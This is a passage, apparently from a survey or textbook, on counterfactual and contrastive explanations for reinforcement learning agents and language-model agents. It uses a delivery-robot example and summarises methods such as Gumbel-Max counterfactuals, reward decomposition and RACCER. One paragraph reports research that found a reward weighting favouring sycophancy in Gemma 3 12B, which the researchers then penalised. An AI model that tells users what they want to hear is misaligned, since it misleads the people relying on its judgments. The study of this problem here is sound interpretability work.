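In the junction example, the expected values of 14 and 12 explain why the robot took the bridge, even if damage then cuts its total to −4. Comparing that −4 with the tunnel's 12 answers a second question, whether the tunnel would have been better on this trip with the same luck. A robot that answers this question with the expected values tells an owner who ended up 16 points worse off than with the tunnel that the bridge was 2 points better. The same-luck comparison matters when someone has to investigate an accident or assign blame. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give the example of medical malpractice, where a claimant has to show that the injury would not have happened without the breach in care.

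The two comparisons are connected. On nine trips in ten, the bridge returns 4 points more than the tunnel, and on the tenth it returns 16 less:

0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−16) = 2

Oberst and Sontag prove that, in general, the expected difference between two policies is the average of the same-luck differences over the episodes that one of them produced. They use these differences to pick out episodes for an expert to review, because a small average can hide a few cases in which the policies lead to very different results.

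A pair of videos can blur the distinction, because each shows a single random run. A viewer who happens to see the robot damaged on the bridge and safe in the tunnel might conclude that the robot chose badly.

### Holding chance fixed

Nothing in the tunnel is random, so it is easy to work out what would have happened there. Suppose the robot could have crossed the bridge slowly, with a 5% risk of damage, rather than fast, with a 10% risk. After a fast crossing damages the robot, its owner asks whether a slow crossing would also have damaged it. A new simulation gives a 5% chance, but it does not account for what the accident reveals about conditions on the bridge.

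To use that evidence, researchers treat luck as a hidden input, u, to a structural causal model:

s′ = g(s, a, u)

Here u covers everything random, such as the wind or the state of the boards. Together, s, a and u determine the next state. The program works out which values of u are compatible with what happened, replaces the action with the foil and reruns the model with those values.

The data don't determine g. Perhaps gusts of wind cause all the damage, and a slow robot withstands half of the gusts that would damage a fast one. A slow crossing would then have had a 50% chance of causing damage. Or perhaps gusts damage only fast robots, and a weak board that gives way only on calm days damages slow ones. A slow crossing would then have been safe. In both cases the records show damage on 10% of fast crossings and 5% of slow ones. More records don't help, because the robot never makes both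 crossings under the same conditions.

Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible outcomes, of which the second occurred.

| Outcome | Probability with the fact | Probability with the foil |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 (occurred) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Two mechanisms produce exactly these probabilities. The foil would have led to outcome 3 under one mechanism and to outcome 4 under the other. Outcome 3 is a strange answer, because the foil makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before.

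They rule out such answers with a condition called *counterfactual stability*. Another outcome j can replace the actual outcome i only if the foil multiplies its probability by a larger factor:

p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i

Unlike outcomes 1 and 3, outcome 4 qualifies, because its probability rises by a factor of 2.5 while outcome 2's stays the same.

The Gumbel-Max model satisfies this condition. It gives each possible outcome j the score log p_j + g_j, where p_j is the outcome's probability and g_j is a random number from the Gumbel distribution. The outcome with the highest score occurs. To hold chance fixed, the program keeps the random numbers and replaces the probabilities with the foil's. Nobody observed the random numbers, so the program draws many sets that would have produced the actual outcome and counts how often each outcome occurs under the foil.

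For the slow crossing, this gives a 50% chance of damage. It also implies that a robot that crossed quickly without damage would also have been undamaged at the slower speed. Both answers are plausible, but they depend on the assumption of stability, which no amount of data can test. From the records alone, we can conclude only that the chance of damage was between 0 and 50%.

### Finding the best alternative in hindsight

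The methods so far require a given foil, but *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) presents a program that searches for one. It takes a recorded sequence of actions and looks for the alternative, with at most k actions changed, that would have had the best result. It could show a doctor whose patient didn't improve which few decisions might have led to a better result if made differently.

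The program works backwards from the end of the record. Let h(s, r, c) be the best total it can expect from state s with r steps and c changes left. It is the larger of two quantities:

- keep the recorded action a: R(s, a) + E[h(s′, r − 1, c)]
- switch to the best other action a′: R(s, a′) + E[h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)]

Tsirtsis and colleagues' method uses the Gumbel-Max model to average over possible next states, given what can be inferred from the record about chance at that step. Some uncertainty usually remains, so the method returns a policy in which later changes depend on the states reached in the altered run. They applied it to synthetic data and to records of cognitive behavioural therapy.

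At the junction with k = 1, the program recommends the tunnel after every trip with damage and no change after every trip without. An owner who consults it only after accidents will always be told that the tunnel was the better route, although the bridge is better on average. Tsirtsis and colleagues present the method as a way to explain outcomes rather than an agent's choices, and the difference matters here because the bridge can be the right choice even on a trip that ends in damage.

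### Agents that act in words

A language-model agent acts by writing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The choice of each token usually involves chance, so researchers have applied the Gumbel-Max model to tokens to ask what the agent would have written in another situation with the same random draws. They therefore usually change the situation or the prompt and see what action results.

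*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows how holding luck fixed when sampling tokens can give a misleading answer about what an agent would have done. In a text adventure, an agent meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. If it had met a lion in the jungle instead, keeping the same luck would make it more likely to choose "2" again. But in the jungle option 2 is to face the lion, so the method keeps the same token while reversing the behaviour.

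Their solution is a three-step method that holds fixed the luck behind the action's meaning, such as whether the action is cautious or brave.

- It infers the luck from the meaning of the observed action, here "cautious".
- It uses that luck to predict the meaning y′ of the action in the new situation s′.
- It converts the meaning back into an action a′.

The last step uses Bayes' rule:

P(a′ | y′, s′) = P(y′ | s′, a′) × P(a′ | s′) / P(y′ | s′)

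Suppose that in the jungle the agent would normally choose option 1 with a probability of 20%, option 2 with 50% and option 3 with 30%, and that options 1 and 3 are cautious. If we assume that the agent would still have been cautious, the probability of option 1 becomes 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 40%, and that of option 3 becomes 60%.

Pona and colleagues tested the method on two writing tasks. In the first, they altered the internal representations of GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, to shift 250 biographies from male to female, and checked whether the person's profession changed as well. In the second, they replaced the last token of a prompt based on a Reddit comment and checked whether the emotion of the continuation changed.

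| Task and model | Changed with the new method | Changed with the token method |
|---|---|---|
| Profession, GPT-2-XL | 4% | 40% |
| Emotion, GPT-2-XL | 2% | 32% |
| Emotion, Llama-3.2-1B | 5% | 37% |

These figures are for categories chosen by people. When another language model invented the categories, the new method still did better, but its rates of change rose to between 12% and 41%.

The results show that the method keeps the chosen feature stable, as designed, but not that its answers are correct. A different last word might really have changed the emotion, in which case keeping it the same would be a mistake. The tested models were also small, although the method needs only samples of a model's output and so could run on much larger ones.

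*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) comes closer to testing accuracy. In the paper, an operator asks a language-model agent to configure a mobile network. The agent chooses the settings, the network runs, and the agent reports the results. The operator then wants to know what would have happened if the request had been different.

The system can save the random numbers used to choose the agent's tokens, but it doesn't know the random conditions that affected the network. A neural network trained on simulated runs therefore infers which conditions probably produced a given result. The system then replays the agent and a simulated network with the new request, using the saved numbers and inferred conditions.

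The "real" network in the experiment was a detailed emulator, so the researchers could rerun it under identical conditions to find the true answer. They compared the method with two ways of simply running the new request again, and had GPT-4 pick the report closest to the truth.

| Measure | Same luck, simulator | New luck, "real" network | New luck, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in data rate | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
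| Average error in delay | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Report chosen as closest | 92% | 8% | 0% |

Keeping random events the same was more useful than having access to the "real" network. This may not hold for systems that are harder to simulate, since the simulator here was a simplified version of the emulator with the same layout.

Farzaneh and colleagues can also produce several reports, each based on a different guess about chance events in the network. They set rules for which reports to keep and when to stop producing them, then tune these rules on cases with known answers. This gives a statistical guarantee that the set will contain an acceptable report at least as often as the operator requires. In their tests, the error rate closely followed the chosen limit. However, the known answers came from rerunning the emulator under identical conditions. A live network can't be rerun this way,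 so the guarantee there would depend on how realistic the emulator is.

### When the simulator is wrong

An inaccurate estimate affects the two questions about the robot differently. Suppose workers have shortened the tunnel to five steps, which makes it worth 15 points, but the robot's action values still put it at 12. The robot took the bridge because it valued the bridge at 14 and the tunnel at 12, so those numbers explain its choice, even though the tunnel's value is out of date. The owner needs the new figure to find out whether the tunnel would have been better. An up-to-date simulator supplies that figure, but it wouldn't explain the choice, because it shows the robot picking the worse route. If the simulation and the agent's own values disagree about which option is better, the agent should report both.

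Oberst and Sontag's 2019 paper shows that a wrong answer about what would have happened can look convincing. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and had a program learn a model of the disease and a treatment policy from the records. They hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the program. Two standard checks rated the learned policy above the original doctors' policy, though it was worse. The same-luck simulations similarly overrated it. According to the model, about 10% of the patients had died but would probably have lived under the new policy.

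For one of these patients, all five simulated alternatives ended in a quick discharge, even though the learned policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. Patients could leave only when all four vital signs were normal and treatment had stopped, but the model had data on only three of the signs, and glucose was the one missing. Because glucose problems were rare, the model had learned that stopping treatment when the other three were normal usually led to discharge. A doctor could spot this mistake by comparing the simulation with the patient's full chart, but not from the overall averages.

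Farzaneh and colleagues have since measured the effect of simulator quality by building four versions of their simulator. The simplest modelled only the loss of radio signal over distance, and the most detailed behaved exactly like the "real" network. The errors fell with each improvement, most sharply at first. A poor simulator distorts the answer both when the program uses it to infer the luck and when the program uses it to replay the run. Some error remained even with the most detailed version, because the program still had to guess the luck from the results.

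## Splitting the difference in value into reasons

An agent that learns action values can always answer "why the bridge rather than the tunnel?" by saying that the bridge had the higher value. This is true but explains nothing, because the agent always takes the action with the highest value, so the same answer would fit every choice it makes. Quoting the two values, 14 and 12, shows the user how strong the preference was but gives no reason for it.

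Designers often build a reward from meaningful parts, then add them into one number before the agent learns from it. For the video game Dota 2, OpenAI summed more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. Nobody can then recover the parts from the agent's values. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) proposed keeping the parts separate from the start, so that they can serve as reasons.

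### One value for each type of reward

Reward decomposition gives the agent the parts as well as the total. If c stands for a type of reward, then

R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a)

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

where both sums run over all the types. Each Q_c is the action value counted in that one type of reward alone. The contrast between a fact a and a foil f is then a list of differences, one per type:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, f)

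| Type of reward | Bridge | Tunnel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −4 | −8 | +4 |
| Damage | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Delivery | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 12 | +2 |

The zero for delivery rules it out as a reason, as Lipton's difference condition does, but nobody has to apply the condition by hand. Damage, which the strict condition left out, stays in the list with a minus sign. The parts add up to the robot's actual preference of 2 points, unlike the averages from Alabdulkarim and colleagues' influence predictors.

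### The smallest set of reasons that is enough

With more than ten types of reward, a full list of differences would be too long for most users. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which has a positive and a negative part. The positive part, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. If d is the total size of the disadvantages, MSX⁺ is the smallest set M for which

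Σ Δ_c > d, summing over the types in M

A program can find MSX⁺ by adding advantages from the largest down until the total exceeds d. For the robot, d is 2 and the advantage in time is 4, so MSX⁺ is {time}.

The negative part, MSX⁻, shows why every advantage in MSX⁺ is needed. To find it, the program removes the smallest advantage from MSX⁺ and adds up the rest to get v. MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than v. Here v is 0, so MSX⁻ is {damage}, and the robot's answer includes both the time saved and the risk.

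The reduction is easier to see with more types. Suppose another robot's choice has advantages of 5 for time, 3 for battery, 1 for noise and 0.5 for wear, and disadvantages of 4 for damage, 2 for crowding and 0.5 for glare. Time and battery total 8, which outweighs all the disadvantages, which total 6.5. Battery is needed because time alone, at 5, would not outweigh damage and crowding, which total 6. The explanation therefore needs only these four of the seven reasons.

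The explanation depends on how the designer divides up the reward, and a fine division can make a simple choice look complicated. If the delivery robot's designer had split time into "time on ramps" and "time on the flat", with an advantage of 2 each, neither alone would outweigh the damage, and the explanation would need both.

The original account also contains a slip. Juozapaitis and colleagues say that both parts of the explanation are empty when there are no disadvantages. But when the foil is waiting, the only difference is a 1-point advantage in time, so d = 0. An empty set adds up to 0, which is not greater than d, so their formula returns {time}. The formula is more helpful here than the description, since an empty explanation would give the user no reason.

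### Why the parts have to learn together

An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture, trained each part of the value separately, as though that type of reward alone would decide all future actions. At the junction, the time part for the action "wait" is −5, calculated as if the robot will take the bridge next, and the damage part is 0, calculated as if it will take the tunnel next. With 20 for delivery, waiting scores 15, more than the bridge's 14, so the robot waits. The values are the same at every later step, so it keeps waiting forever.

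Juozapaitis and colleagues observed this kind of failure in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure. In the cell directly below the treasure, the separately trained agent walked into a wall until the episode ended. It did this because, for every move except the one that reached the treasure, the gold part of its values predicted an extra reward from gold that the agent never went to collect.

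Their solution is to find the action with the highest total value in the next state and update every part assuming the agent will take that action. They prove that, when the agent stores its values in a table, this leads to the best policy and the correct value for each part. In the grid world, the learned parts were almost identical to the exact values.

They also applied decomposition to *Lunar Lander*, a simulation in which an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it safely. Its designers had added *shaping rewards*, which guide learning by rewarding progress such as slowing down. Near the ground, where avoiding a crash should matter most, the agent's preferences depended almost entirely on the shaping rewards for speed and distance from the landing pad. In the separately trained agent, some reward types that could only give penalties had large positive values, and the researchers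 traced this error to the algorithm that adjusted the network. A single total value would probably have hidden both problems.

### Values computed from predictions

"Time +4" is a reason in points, and it doesn't tell the user how long either route takes. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, have the agent predict quantities that people already understand, such as fuel use or change in altitude. The designer chooses the quantities. For each action, the agent learns to predict how much of each will accumulate if it takes that action and then follows its own policy. A second network, the combining function C, turns the n predictions into the action value:

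Q(s, a) = C(F₁(s, a), …, Fₙ(s, a))

Lin and colleagues call these *embedded self-predictions*, because they concern the agent's own future behaviour and form part of its value. The delivery robot might predict 4 steps, a 10% chance of damage and one delivery for the bridge, and 8 steps, no damage and one delivery for the tunnel. If C multiplies these by −1, −20 and 20 and adds the results, the values are again 14 and 12. The explanation can now include "4 steps rather than 8" and show that this difference was worth 4 points.

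C can also be a curve, in which case the points lost per step vary. Suppose each extra step matters more than the last, so that a route of n steps loses n²/8 points. The fourth step then loses about 1 point and the eighth about 2. Lin and colleagues use a technique called *integrated gradients*, which moves in a straight line from the foil's predictions to the fact's and averages the change in points per unit of each quantity along the way. Between 8 steps and 4, the average is 1.5 points per step, so the bridge gains 4 × 1.5 = 6 points for time. It loses 2 for damage, and the total of 4 matches the difference between the new values, 16 and 12. The program can then find the minimal sufficient explanation from these contributions.

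Lin and colleagues call an explanation *sound* if its contributions add up to the difference in value. That is a weak test by itself. In the original example, "time +2, damage 0" also adds up to 2, although it leaves out a risk that the robot took into account. Integrated gradients avoid this mistake because they take their weights from C. When quantities interact, however, a path other than the straight line could divide the same total into different contributions.

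### What the self-predicting agents did

Lin and colleagues compared their agents with ordinary deep Q-learning agents in three environments, training each kind ten times.

| Environment | Quantities predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Changes in distance, speed and tilt, engine use, safe landing | No measurable loss of performance |
| Cart Pole, balancing a pole on a moving cart | Position, pole angle and their speeds | No measurable loss of performance |
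| Tug of War, a strategy game built in StarCraft 2 | 17 or 131 quantities, mainly damage by each type of unit | As good as the ordinary agents or better |

In Tug of War, the agent with 17 predictions won nearly every game by the end of training. A network of the same shape that was not trained on the predictions consistently failed to learn, probably because it had to pass all its information through 17 numbers with no guidance about what they should represent. The prediction errors were small in all three environments by the end of training.

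Some explanations exposed mistakes. In one case, the agent had learned to keep its cart away from the right edge of the track but not the left. When the cart was near the right edge, the agent pushed left, and the main reason was the cart's position. In the mirror image of that situation, it should have pushed right, but it pushed left again, towards the nearer edge, and the reason given was the angle of the pole.

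In one game of Tug of War, the agent faced a large attack on its bottom base. It had enough money to defend the base but bought only one building and lost. The explanation showed that the agent had predicted that buying more would defend the base, but it preferred to save its money because it expected to do heavy damage in the top lane later. Its usual training opponent had never beaten it with such an attack, so Lin and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of opponents.

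### Why build the explanation into the agent?

A separate explainer can give plausible reasons that played no part in the decision. Lin and colleagues make this criticism of van der Waa and colleagues' simulated trajectories, which come from outside the calculation that produced the preference. With embedded predictions, the explanation uses the quantities that determined the value, even if some are out of date, as with the shortened tunnel.

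This faithfulness has a limit. The explanation shows, for example, that the agent expected damage to its top base, but it doesn't show what in the game led to that prediction, which still comes from an ordinary neural network.

The main drawback is that the designer has to choose the quantities and train the agent to predict them. An existing agent with a single value for each action doesn't make these predictions. The quantities also have to contain enough information to support a good policy, though a single quantity equal to the total reward would do that without explaining anything. Lin and colleagues reply that many applications already have meaningful quantities, and that the usual alternative, highlighting parts of an image, leaves more to the viewer's interpretation.

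Language models may reduce some of this work. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim and colleagues have a language model rewrite the code of a controller's reward function so that it returns named components instead of one number. This gives the reward for each component at each step, but the long-run values still have to be estimated. If a separate model does that after training, its estimates may not add up to the values the agent used. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) instead builds the decomposition into actor-critic agents, a broad class in which one part chooses actions and another estimates their value. The decomposition is meant to help designers find out why learning fails.

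### When the weights can change

The delivery robot's designer decided that damage costs 20 points. An owner with a fragile parcel might disagree. Multi-objective reinforcement learning leaves such trade-offs open by giving each objective a weight:

Q(s, a) = Σ w_c Q_c(s, a)

The bridge beats the tunnel when 4 × w_time is greater than 2 × w_damage. The robot can therefore add to its answer that it would prefer the tunnel if damage counted more than twice as much as time.

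Changing the weights without retraining can give wrong values, because each Q_c is calculated for the old policy. If damage counts three times as much, the bridge falls to 10 and the tunnel stays at 12, which is correct. But the old parts put waiting at 9, because they are based on the robot crossing the bridge afterward. A robot with the new preferences would take the tunnel after waiting, for a value of 11. Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026) point out in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* that the best policy can vary sharply with the weights, so the error may be much larger in complex tasks.

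The same limit applies to *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (Ide, Someya and colleagues, 2026), which divides the value of footballers' actions into adjustable weights and expected tactical quantities learned from 95 professional matches. Changing the weights therefore shows how a different coach might value a run, assuming that everyone keeps playing as they did in those matches.

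Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, write that methods for explaining multi-objective agents are still scarce. Their method groups short stretches of an agent's movement into patterns of behaviour, trains a new policy without one of the patterns, and measures how the return for each objective changes. For instance, a simulated running robot may use long leaps for speed and short strides to save energy. If removing the leaps lowers speed and saves energy, the leaps were part of how the agent balanced the two. The new policy serves as a foil policy, but each pattern requires training a separate one.

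### Two agents with different preferences

An owner choosing between two robots may want to know why one takes the bridge where the other takes the tunnel. The reason could be a different preference, or one robot could simply be worse at the task. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, try to separate the two. They run one agent until the other would choose differently, then let each continue from that state for up to ten steps. They count the disagreement as one of preference if it meets three conditions:

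- Both agents strongly favour their own action.
- Both give the starting state a similar value.
- Each values the state it ends in about as highly as the other values its own.

The last condition filters out differences in ability, because a weaker agent tends to end up somewhere that it values less.

They tested this on a simulated car merging into a lane that contained another car. A cautious agent slowed down and merged behind the other car. The researchers trained more agents, each with more weight on progress than the last, and compared each with the cautious one.

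| Weight on progress | Disagreements with the cautious agent | Classed as preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 |

The classification matched how the agents drove. The agent with a weight of 1 merged behind the other car, while those with higher weights sped up and merged in front. When the researchers compared agents with identical weights, or a trained agent with a barely trained one, they found between 1,843 and 3,000 disagreements per pair and classified none of them as preference.

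The final explanation lists the features that differ significantly between the states where the two agents end up. The cautious agent "prefers" smaller values of x, y, heading and speed, and a larger steering angle. A user has to work out that this means driving more slowly and staying further back.

The test for strong preference also depends on the scale of the rewards. It converts each agent's action values into shares with a function called softmax, and the average of the two agents' top shares must exceed 0.8. The values 14, 13 and 12 give the bridge a share of 0.67. Multiplying every reward by ten would raise that share to almost 1 without changing what the robot does.

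With self-predicting agents, the comparison could be more direct. Suppose two robots both expect that crossing the bridge will take 4 steps and carry a 10% chance of damage, but the second takes the tunnel because it counts damage three times as heavily as the first does. The robots then differ in their preferences. If the second robot instead takes the tunnel because it predicts a 40% chance of damage on the bridge, they disagree about the facts, and the owner can check which one is right.

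### Rewards for language models

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, which scores a response with a single number. This recreates the original problem, since nobody can tell from a higher score what was better about the response. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) instead compute the reward as a weighted sum of scores on separate criteria. They turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. Language models score each response on these criteria, so the difference between two responses' rewards splits into reasons as the robot's 2 points do.

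The split revealed that the weight on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was positive for one model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, although the constitution discourages it. Gaebler and colleagues had estimated the weights from rankings that language models produced with the constitution as a guide. They changed the sycophancy weight to a penalty, selected the responses that scored best under the new reward, and trained the model on those. After this training, the model's rating of a text changed much less than before when users said they liked or disliked it.

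However, this decomposition explains the reward, not the trained model's choice of words. The robot calculates its four points for time when it chooses the bridge, but a language model trained on a weighted sum doesn't have to calculate that sum when it writes. The criteria therefore show what training encouraged, but not why the model gave a particular answer. Behaviour that no criterion covers can also change unnoticed.

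Splitting a reward into separate scores also doesn't guarantee that it ranks responses well. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) examines reward models that score helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On some tests, style could dominate the total and lead to the wrong ranking. Training the five scores together with a single overall preference score reduced the problem.

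*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate language model to suggest reasons, such as "gives a concrete example", for an existing reward model's preferences. It tests each reason by adding the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. Across three reward models, between 38% and 48% of the trained explainers' reasons passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, without this training. Some reasons may have failed because the rewriting changed more than the feature being tested. Still, more than half the reasons failed at least one test, whereas the parts of a built-in weighted sum always add up to the score.

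## What would have had to be different for the agent to choose the foil

An owner who learns that the bridge beat the tunnel by 2 points may still want to know what would have sent the robot through the tunnel. A state-based contrast answers this with a different state in which the agent, following the same policy, chooses the foil f. Many such states usually exist, so the search keeps the one closest to the real state s:

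s* = the state s′ with the smallest d(s, s′) for which π(s′) = f

Here d is the distance between two states. The features that differ between s and s* give the second half of Miller's pair, the values the foil would have needed.

This type of explanation comes from work on classifiers. A bank whose program rejects a loan might tell the applicant that an extra $500 of income would have been enough. As Gajcin and Dusparic recount, Wachter and colleagues found such changes by minimising the sum of two penalties, one for missing the desired output and one for distance from the original case. Olson and colleagues adapted the idea to agents that play Atari games. Their program compresses a game image into a short list of numbers, looks for the closest list for which the agent would choose the foil, and turns that list back into an image.

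### Two true answers at the junction

If the risk of damage on the bridge is p, the bridge is worth 16 − 20p points. A tunnel of n steps is worth 20 − n. The robot therefore takes the tunnel when

20 − n > 16 − 20p, or p > (n − 4) / 20

With an 8-step tunnel, the robot switches once the risk exceeds 20%. With a 10% risk, it switches once the tunnel is shorter than 6 steps. Both answers are true, and which one the user hears depends on the distance measure, because nothing at the junction determines how many steps are equivalent to ten percentage points of risk.

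Suppose the designer divides each change by the feature's largest possible value, 100% for the risk and 20 steps for the tunnel. The risk then has to rise by just over 0.1. The tunnel can lose only whole steps, so it has to shrink by 3/20, or 0.15. The robot cites the risk because its change is smaller. If the designer instead divides by how much each feature typically varies, say 2 percentage points for the risk and 3 steps for the tunnel, the changes are just over 5 for the risk and 1 for the tunnel, so the robot cites the tunnel.

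A combination of smaller changes can be closer than either single change. If 10 percentage points and 2 steps each count as a distance of 1, each single change is at least 1 away. A 7-step tunnel and a risk just over 15% together also reverse the choice, at a straight-line distance of about √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71. Many methods for classifiers therefore add a penalty for each feature they change, since people find explanations with fewer changes easier to follow.

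Both answers assume that the risk and the tunnel's length are part of the robot's state. If the state contains only the robot's position, the robot will keep crossing the bridge however dangerous it becomes. The 20% threshold would then describe the best policy rather than the robot's own.

A different goal could also have led the agent to choose the foil. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a self-driving taxi that takes a long route to collect another passenger. It would have taken the short route if its goal had been to deliver the passenger already on board.

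### When the nearest state is out of reach

An agent's states follow from one another, unlike loan applications, which are separate cases. Two states can look almost identical and still be many actions apart, like positions on either side of a long wall. If an explanation describes a similar state in which the agent would have chosen the foil, a user may take a long time to reach that state, and chance events may change the agent's choice in the meantime.

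*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) therefore measures distance by the actions the agent would have to take. Its program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the real state to one where the agent chooses the foil, and gives each sequence three penalty scores.

- Reachability, R, is the number of actions in A.
- Fidelity, F, is 1 minus the probability that the agent would take those actions. They obtain the probabilities by applying softmax to the action values.
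- Stochastic uncertainty, S, is 1 minus the probability that the agent chooses the foil after A.

The total to minimise is

L = αR + βF + γS

where α, β and γ are weights. They illustrate fidelity with an agent that needs a key to open a door and prefers the blue key to the red one. "I would have gone to the door if I had picked up the red key" may be true, but it gives the wrong impression of an agent that normally takes the blue key.

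At the junction, reachability rules out the answer about the tunnel's length, because the robot can't shorten the tunnel. But suppose that rain raises the risk on the bridge to 25%, that each wait brings a 30% chance of rain, and that rain doesn't stop once it starts. If the robot waits, it can then reach a state where it prefers the tunnel. The table uses equal weights and divides the number of actions by 20, the maximum length in Gajcin and Dusparic's experiments.

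| Waits | R | F | S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.42 |

The total is lowest at five or six waits, so the explanation would be "I would take the tunnel if I waited here five or six times". This is an odd explanation because the robot never waits. Fidelity should prevent it, but F is already close to its maximum after two unlikely actions, so further ones add almost nothing to it. Measuring the average improbability of each action, or giving fidelity a larger weight, might work better.

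Finding the sequence requires a simulator and a tree search. Starting from the real state, the program repeatedly picks a promising state, tries every action from it and updates its estimates of which branches to explore. In the experiments it did this 300 times per explanation and ran each sequence ten times to estimate S. It then discarded states where the agent didn't choose the foil and returned the best-scoring one that remained.

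### What the search finds and misses

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, a method by Huber and colleagues. GANterfactual-RL trains a neural network on recorded states to turn a state where the agent takes one action into a similar state where it takes another. In the first test environment, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid has to shoot a dragon from the same row or column, but trees and walls can grow back and block the shot. In the second, Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid where icy squares can leave it stuck.

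| Measure | GANterfactual-RL, dragon | RACCER, dragon | GANterfactual-RL, lake | RACCER, lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced a state | 100% | 75% | 100% | 81% |
| State obeyed the game's rules | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agent chose the foil there | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |

GANterfactual-RL always produced a state, but in about half of those states the agent would not have chosen the foil. RACCER checks that the agent would choose the foil before it returns a state, so its perfect score on this test follows from its design. RACCER also did far better on reachability, fidelity and uncertainty, but it directly optimises those three measures. Gajcin and Dusparic gave the worst possible score on all three to any GANterfactual-RL state they could not find within 20 actions.

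Some of RACCER's failures occur because the agent is competent. In 123 of 500 dragon cases, it found no state where the agent would choose the foil, and in 80 of those a well-trained agent would never choose it. For example, if the dragon is in the rightmost column, the agent never has a reason to move left. In Frozen Lake, a well-trained agent would never choose the foil in 72 of the 77 failures. In such cases, the only state-based answer to "why didn't you go left?" is that the agent never goes left there. An outcome-based contrast still works, because a simulator can force the agent to go left and show what happens.

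Designers also need to explain agents that aren't yet competent, and Gajcin and Dusparic repeated the test on agents trained for a tenth of the time. In Frozen Lake, the share of GANterfactual-RL's answers that were valid fell from 46% to 20%, probably because half-trained agents act partly at random and so give the network no clear pattern to learn. RACCER still gave answers of similar quality, but in Frozen Lake it found one in only 44% of cases, down from 81%.

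### A test on a bike-sharing system

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* applies these methods to a larger problem, a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. An agent moves up to ten bikes at a time between five stations to prevent shortages. Its state has 38 features, including the weather, the type of day and the number of bikes at each station.

The study adds two faster versions of RACCER that replace the tree search with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best sequences found so far. RACCER-Advance searches from the present state for future actions that would lead the agent to decide differently. RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and changes the agent's earlier actions. *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025) calls these forward and backward counterfactuals. For the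 delivery robot, "if I wait for rain, I'll take the tunnel" is forward, and "if I had left the depot an hour later, in the rain, I would have taken the tunnel" is backward. The question "why did you take the bridge?" is about the past, so the backward form fits it better, while the forward form is more useful to someone who can influence the next trip.

The researchers selected 100 of the 306 states that the agent encountered, choosing those with a large gap between its best and worst actions.

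| Measure | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training before use | About 14 hours | None | None | None |
| Time per explanation | Under 1 millisecond | 191 seconds | 35 seconds | 71 seconds |
| Features changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |
| Plausible states | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All four methods produced a state in 99% of cases. A state was implausible if it broke a basic constraint, such as a station having more bikes than it can hold. At these speeds, GANterfactual-RL's total time, including training, falls below RACCER's after about 260 explanations and below RACCER-Advance's after about 1,400.

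Even the sparsest method changed 31% of the features, or about 12 of the 38. It isn't much use to tell a person running the scheme that the agent would have moved different bikes if these twelve features had been different. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether anyone could follow such an explanation.

The 99% is also for an easier task than explaining a named foil, because the researchers counted any state in which the agent chose a different combination of source, destination and number of bikes. They set no target action because there were about 250 combinations. Gajcin's thesis, which includes a case study of the same scheme, likewise concludes that RACCER struggles with large numbers of actions. An operator who asks "why station 3 rather than station 4?" would need a search that the researchers didn't test.

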